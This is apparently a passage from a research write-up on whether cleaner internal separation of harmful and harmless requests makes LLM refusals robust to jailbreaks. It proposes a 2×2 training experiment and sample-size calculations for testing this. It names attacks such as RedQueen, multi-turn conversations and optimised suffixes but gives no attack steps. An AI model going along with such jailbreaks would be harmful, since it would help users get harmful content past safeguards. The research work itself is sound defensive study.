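The separation loss consistently reduced over-refusal, but it lowered attack success only for Mistral. That improvement came from one attack, RedQueen, whose success rate dropped from 30% to 13.5%. For Llama and Qwen, almost all of the protection came from the rest of the training.

This is still a useful result, because a model that refuses fewer harmless requests at the same attack success rate is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A developer might be able to give up some of that gain to make the model refuse more harmful requests. Lu and colleagues also found that, without the separation loss, adding 500 harmless requests that sounded harmful almost eliminated the protection against multi-turn attacks. The separation loss may therefore help a model learn from such examples without losing that protection.

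However, the comparison can't isolate separation as the cause. The separation loss pushes refusals away from helpful answers, so it may change how the model refuses as well as how it represents harm. No version used the separation loss without the erase loss. The researchers showed separation with plots and angles between activations, but did not report how well a probe separated new prompts. They also didn't measure whether training strengthened the link between recognizing harm and refusing.

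### A 2×2 experiment

A better experiment would train four versions of one model: one with training that increases separation, one with training that strengthens the link from recognition to refusal, one with both, and one with neither. All four would get the same refusal examples and the same number of training steps. HARC trained harmfulness and refusal together, so it can't replace the versions that change only one of them.

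The separation training would use matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. Its loss would widen the gap between them along the harmfulness direction and penalise any movement along the refusal direction. The link training would freeze the layers up to the point of measurement, so that separation there couldn't change, and train only the layers above. Researchers would copy the harmfulness component from a harmful request into its harmless partner and train the model to refuse. They would also copy the component from the harmless request into the harmful one and train the model to answer. The versions without link training would be trained on the same requests, but with an unrelated component copied and the usual reply to each request as the target.

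Before testing any attacks, the researchers would check that each treatment had changed only what it was supposed to. They would measure separation on new matched prompts, using the controls described earlier for wording and cutoffs. To measure the link between representation and refusal, they would move the representations of harmless requests part of the way towards the harmful average and record how much refusal increased. If the separation training also made this increase larger, the experiment would have the same confound as X-Boundary.

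The four versions must also have the same over-refusal rate. One way to achieve this would be to shift each version slightly along its refusal direction until it refuses 5% of a separate set of harmless requests.

The formula for refusal under attack, ab + (1 − a)c, roughly predicts the results if safety depends on linking recognition to refusal. Suppose separation training raises recognition under attack (a) from 80% to 95%, link training raises refusal of recognised requests (b) from 50% to 90%, and the model refuses 2% of unrecognised requests (c).

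| Version | Recognises (a) | Refuses if recognised (b) | Refusal under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | 50% | 40.4% |
| More separation | 95% | 50% | 47.6% |
| Stronger link | 80% | 90% | 72.4% |
| Both | 95% | 90% | 85.6% |

Separation adds 7.2 points when the link between detecting harm and refusing is weak and 13.2 when it is strong. If wider separation itself protects a model, separation training should produce a clear gain even without link training. If the model doesn't use the separating information, separation training should add nothing, with or without link training. A gain from link training alone would do little to distinguish these views, because training a model to refuse when it detects harm should help under any of them.

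One training run per version would not be enough. If refusal rates varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, each version would need about eight runs to give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result when the 7.2-point gain is real. Detecting the six-point difference between the two gains with the same probability would take about 22 runs of each version.

### Predicting the robustness of new models

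The claim that cleaner separability predicts robustness needs a fair test on new models. Researchers should choose the layer, token, prompts and separability measure before they see any attack results. If they tried 20 unrelated scores and kept the best, it would have a 64% chance of looking significant at the usual 5% level.

Truong followed this approach for the main measurement in a study of small networks. Truong used five pairs of training runs to develop the method, then fixed the rules and trained ten new pairs to test it. The two runs in a pair shared starting weights and training order, so Truong counted each pair as one unit in the statistics. Truong also checked that the outcome was reproducible before trying to predict it. Repeated measurements of the same snapshot varied little compared with the differences between snapshots (reliability 0.934).

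How many models does such a test need? For a correlation r, a standard approximation is

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(r)]² + 3,

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, 0.84 to 80% power, and artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. For a correlation of 0.5, artanh(r) is 0.549, so the calculation is (2.80/0.549)² + 3, or about 29 models. A correlation of 0.3 would take about 85. In their DeepSight study, Zhang and colleagues ran their internal measurements on 11 models, enough to reliably detect only correlations of about 0.76 or more.

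Measurement noise increases the number of models needed. If the measures of separation and robustness each have a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as 0.4 on average, and detecting it will take about 47 models.

The calculation also assumes that the models are independent. Models from one family often share training data and methods, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models. For families of m models each, a rough estimate of the effective number is

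n / [1 + (m − 1)ρₛρᵣ],

where ρₛ and ρᵣ measure how similar models in the same family are in separation and in robustness. If both are 0.7, then 30 models in six families of five count as only about 10. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 would then take around 86 models instead of 29. Zhang and colleagues' 11 models came from only six developers.

Researchers could train many small models from scratch to get more independent examples, although the results might not hold for large chatbots. If they use existing chatbots, they should develop the prediction on some model families and test it on others.

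Researchers should test robustness with attacks that were not used to develop the score. The attacks should include disguised requests, optimised suffixes, prefixes and multi-turn conversations, because separation may predict resistance to some but not others. Researchers should also fine-tune every model on the same harmful and harmless datasets, repeating each run several times. They should analyse jailbreaks and fine-tuning separately and report over-refusal for both.

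Finally, separation has to add something to the plain refusal rate, which is also cheap to measure. Suppose that separation has a correlation of 0.5 with robustness, the refusal rate has a correlation of 0.7 with robustness, and the two predictors have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. The correlation between separation and robustness among models with the same refusal rate would be

(0.5 − 0.6 × 0.7) / √[(1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.7²)] ≈ 0.14.

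The refusal rate would already provide most of the information that separation appears to add. Detecting the remaining 0.14 would take about 400 independent models. A gain that small would also have little practical use, so a study could reasonably aim to detect only larger ones.

### What the possible results would mean

The tests could support different views, since separation might predict robustness across new models even though increasing it had no effect in the 2×2 experiment.

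| Test | Possible result | What it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing harmfulness | The refusal gap shrinks, while general ability and unrelated refusals survive | The model uses the harmfulness information to refuse |
| Erasing harmfulness | The refusal gap survives, and new probes can't detect harmfulness | The information goes unused, unless the model has a backup that the probes missed |
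| 2×2 experiment | More separation clearly reduces attack success without link training | Cleaner separation itself makes a model safer |
| 2×2 experiment | More separation helps mainly when the link is strong | Safety depends on linking recognition to refusal |
| 2×2 experiment | More separation doesn't help with either link | The extra separation goes unused, or the model already had enough |
| Prediction | Separation predicts robustness in new families and improves on the refusal rate | Separation is a useful sign of safety, whether or not it is a cause |
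| Prediction | Separation predicts robustness but adds nothing to the refusal rate | Separation and refusal probably share a cause, and the refusal rate is enough |
| Prediction | Separation doesn't predict robustness in a large enough study | Separation scores are a poor way to compare the safety of models |
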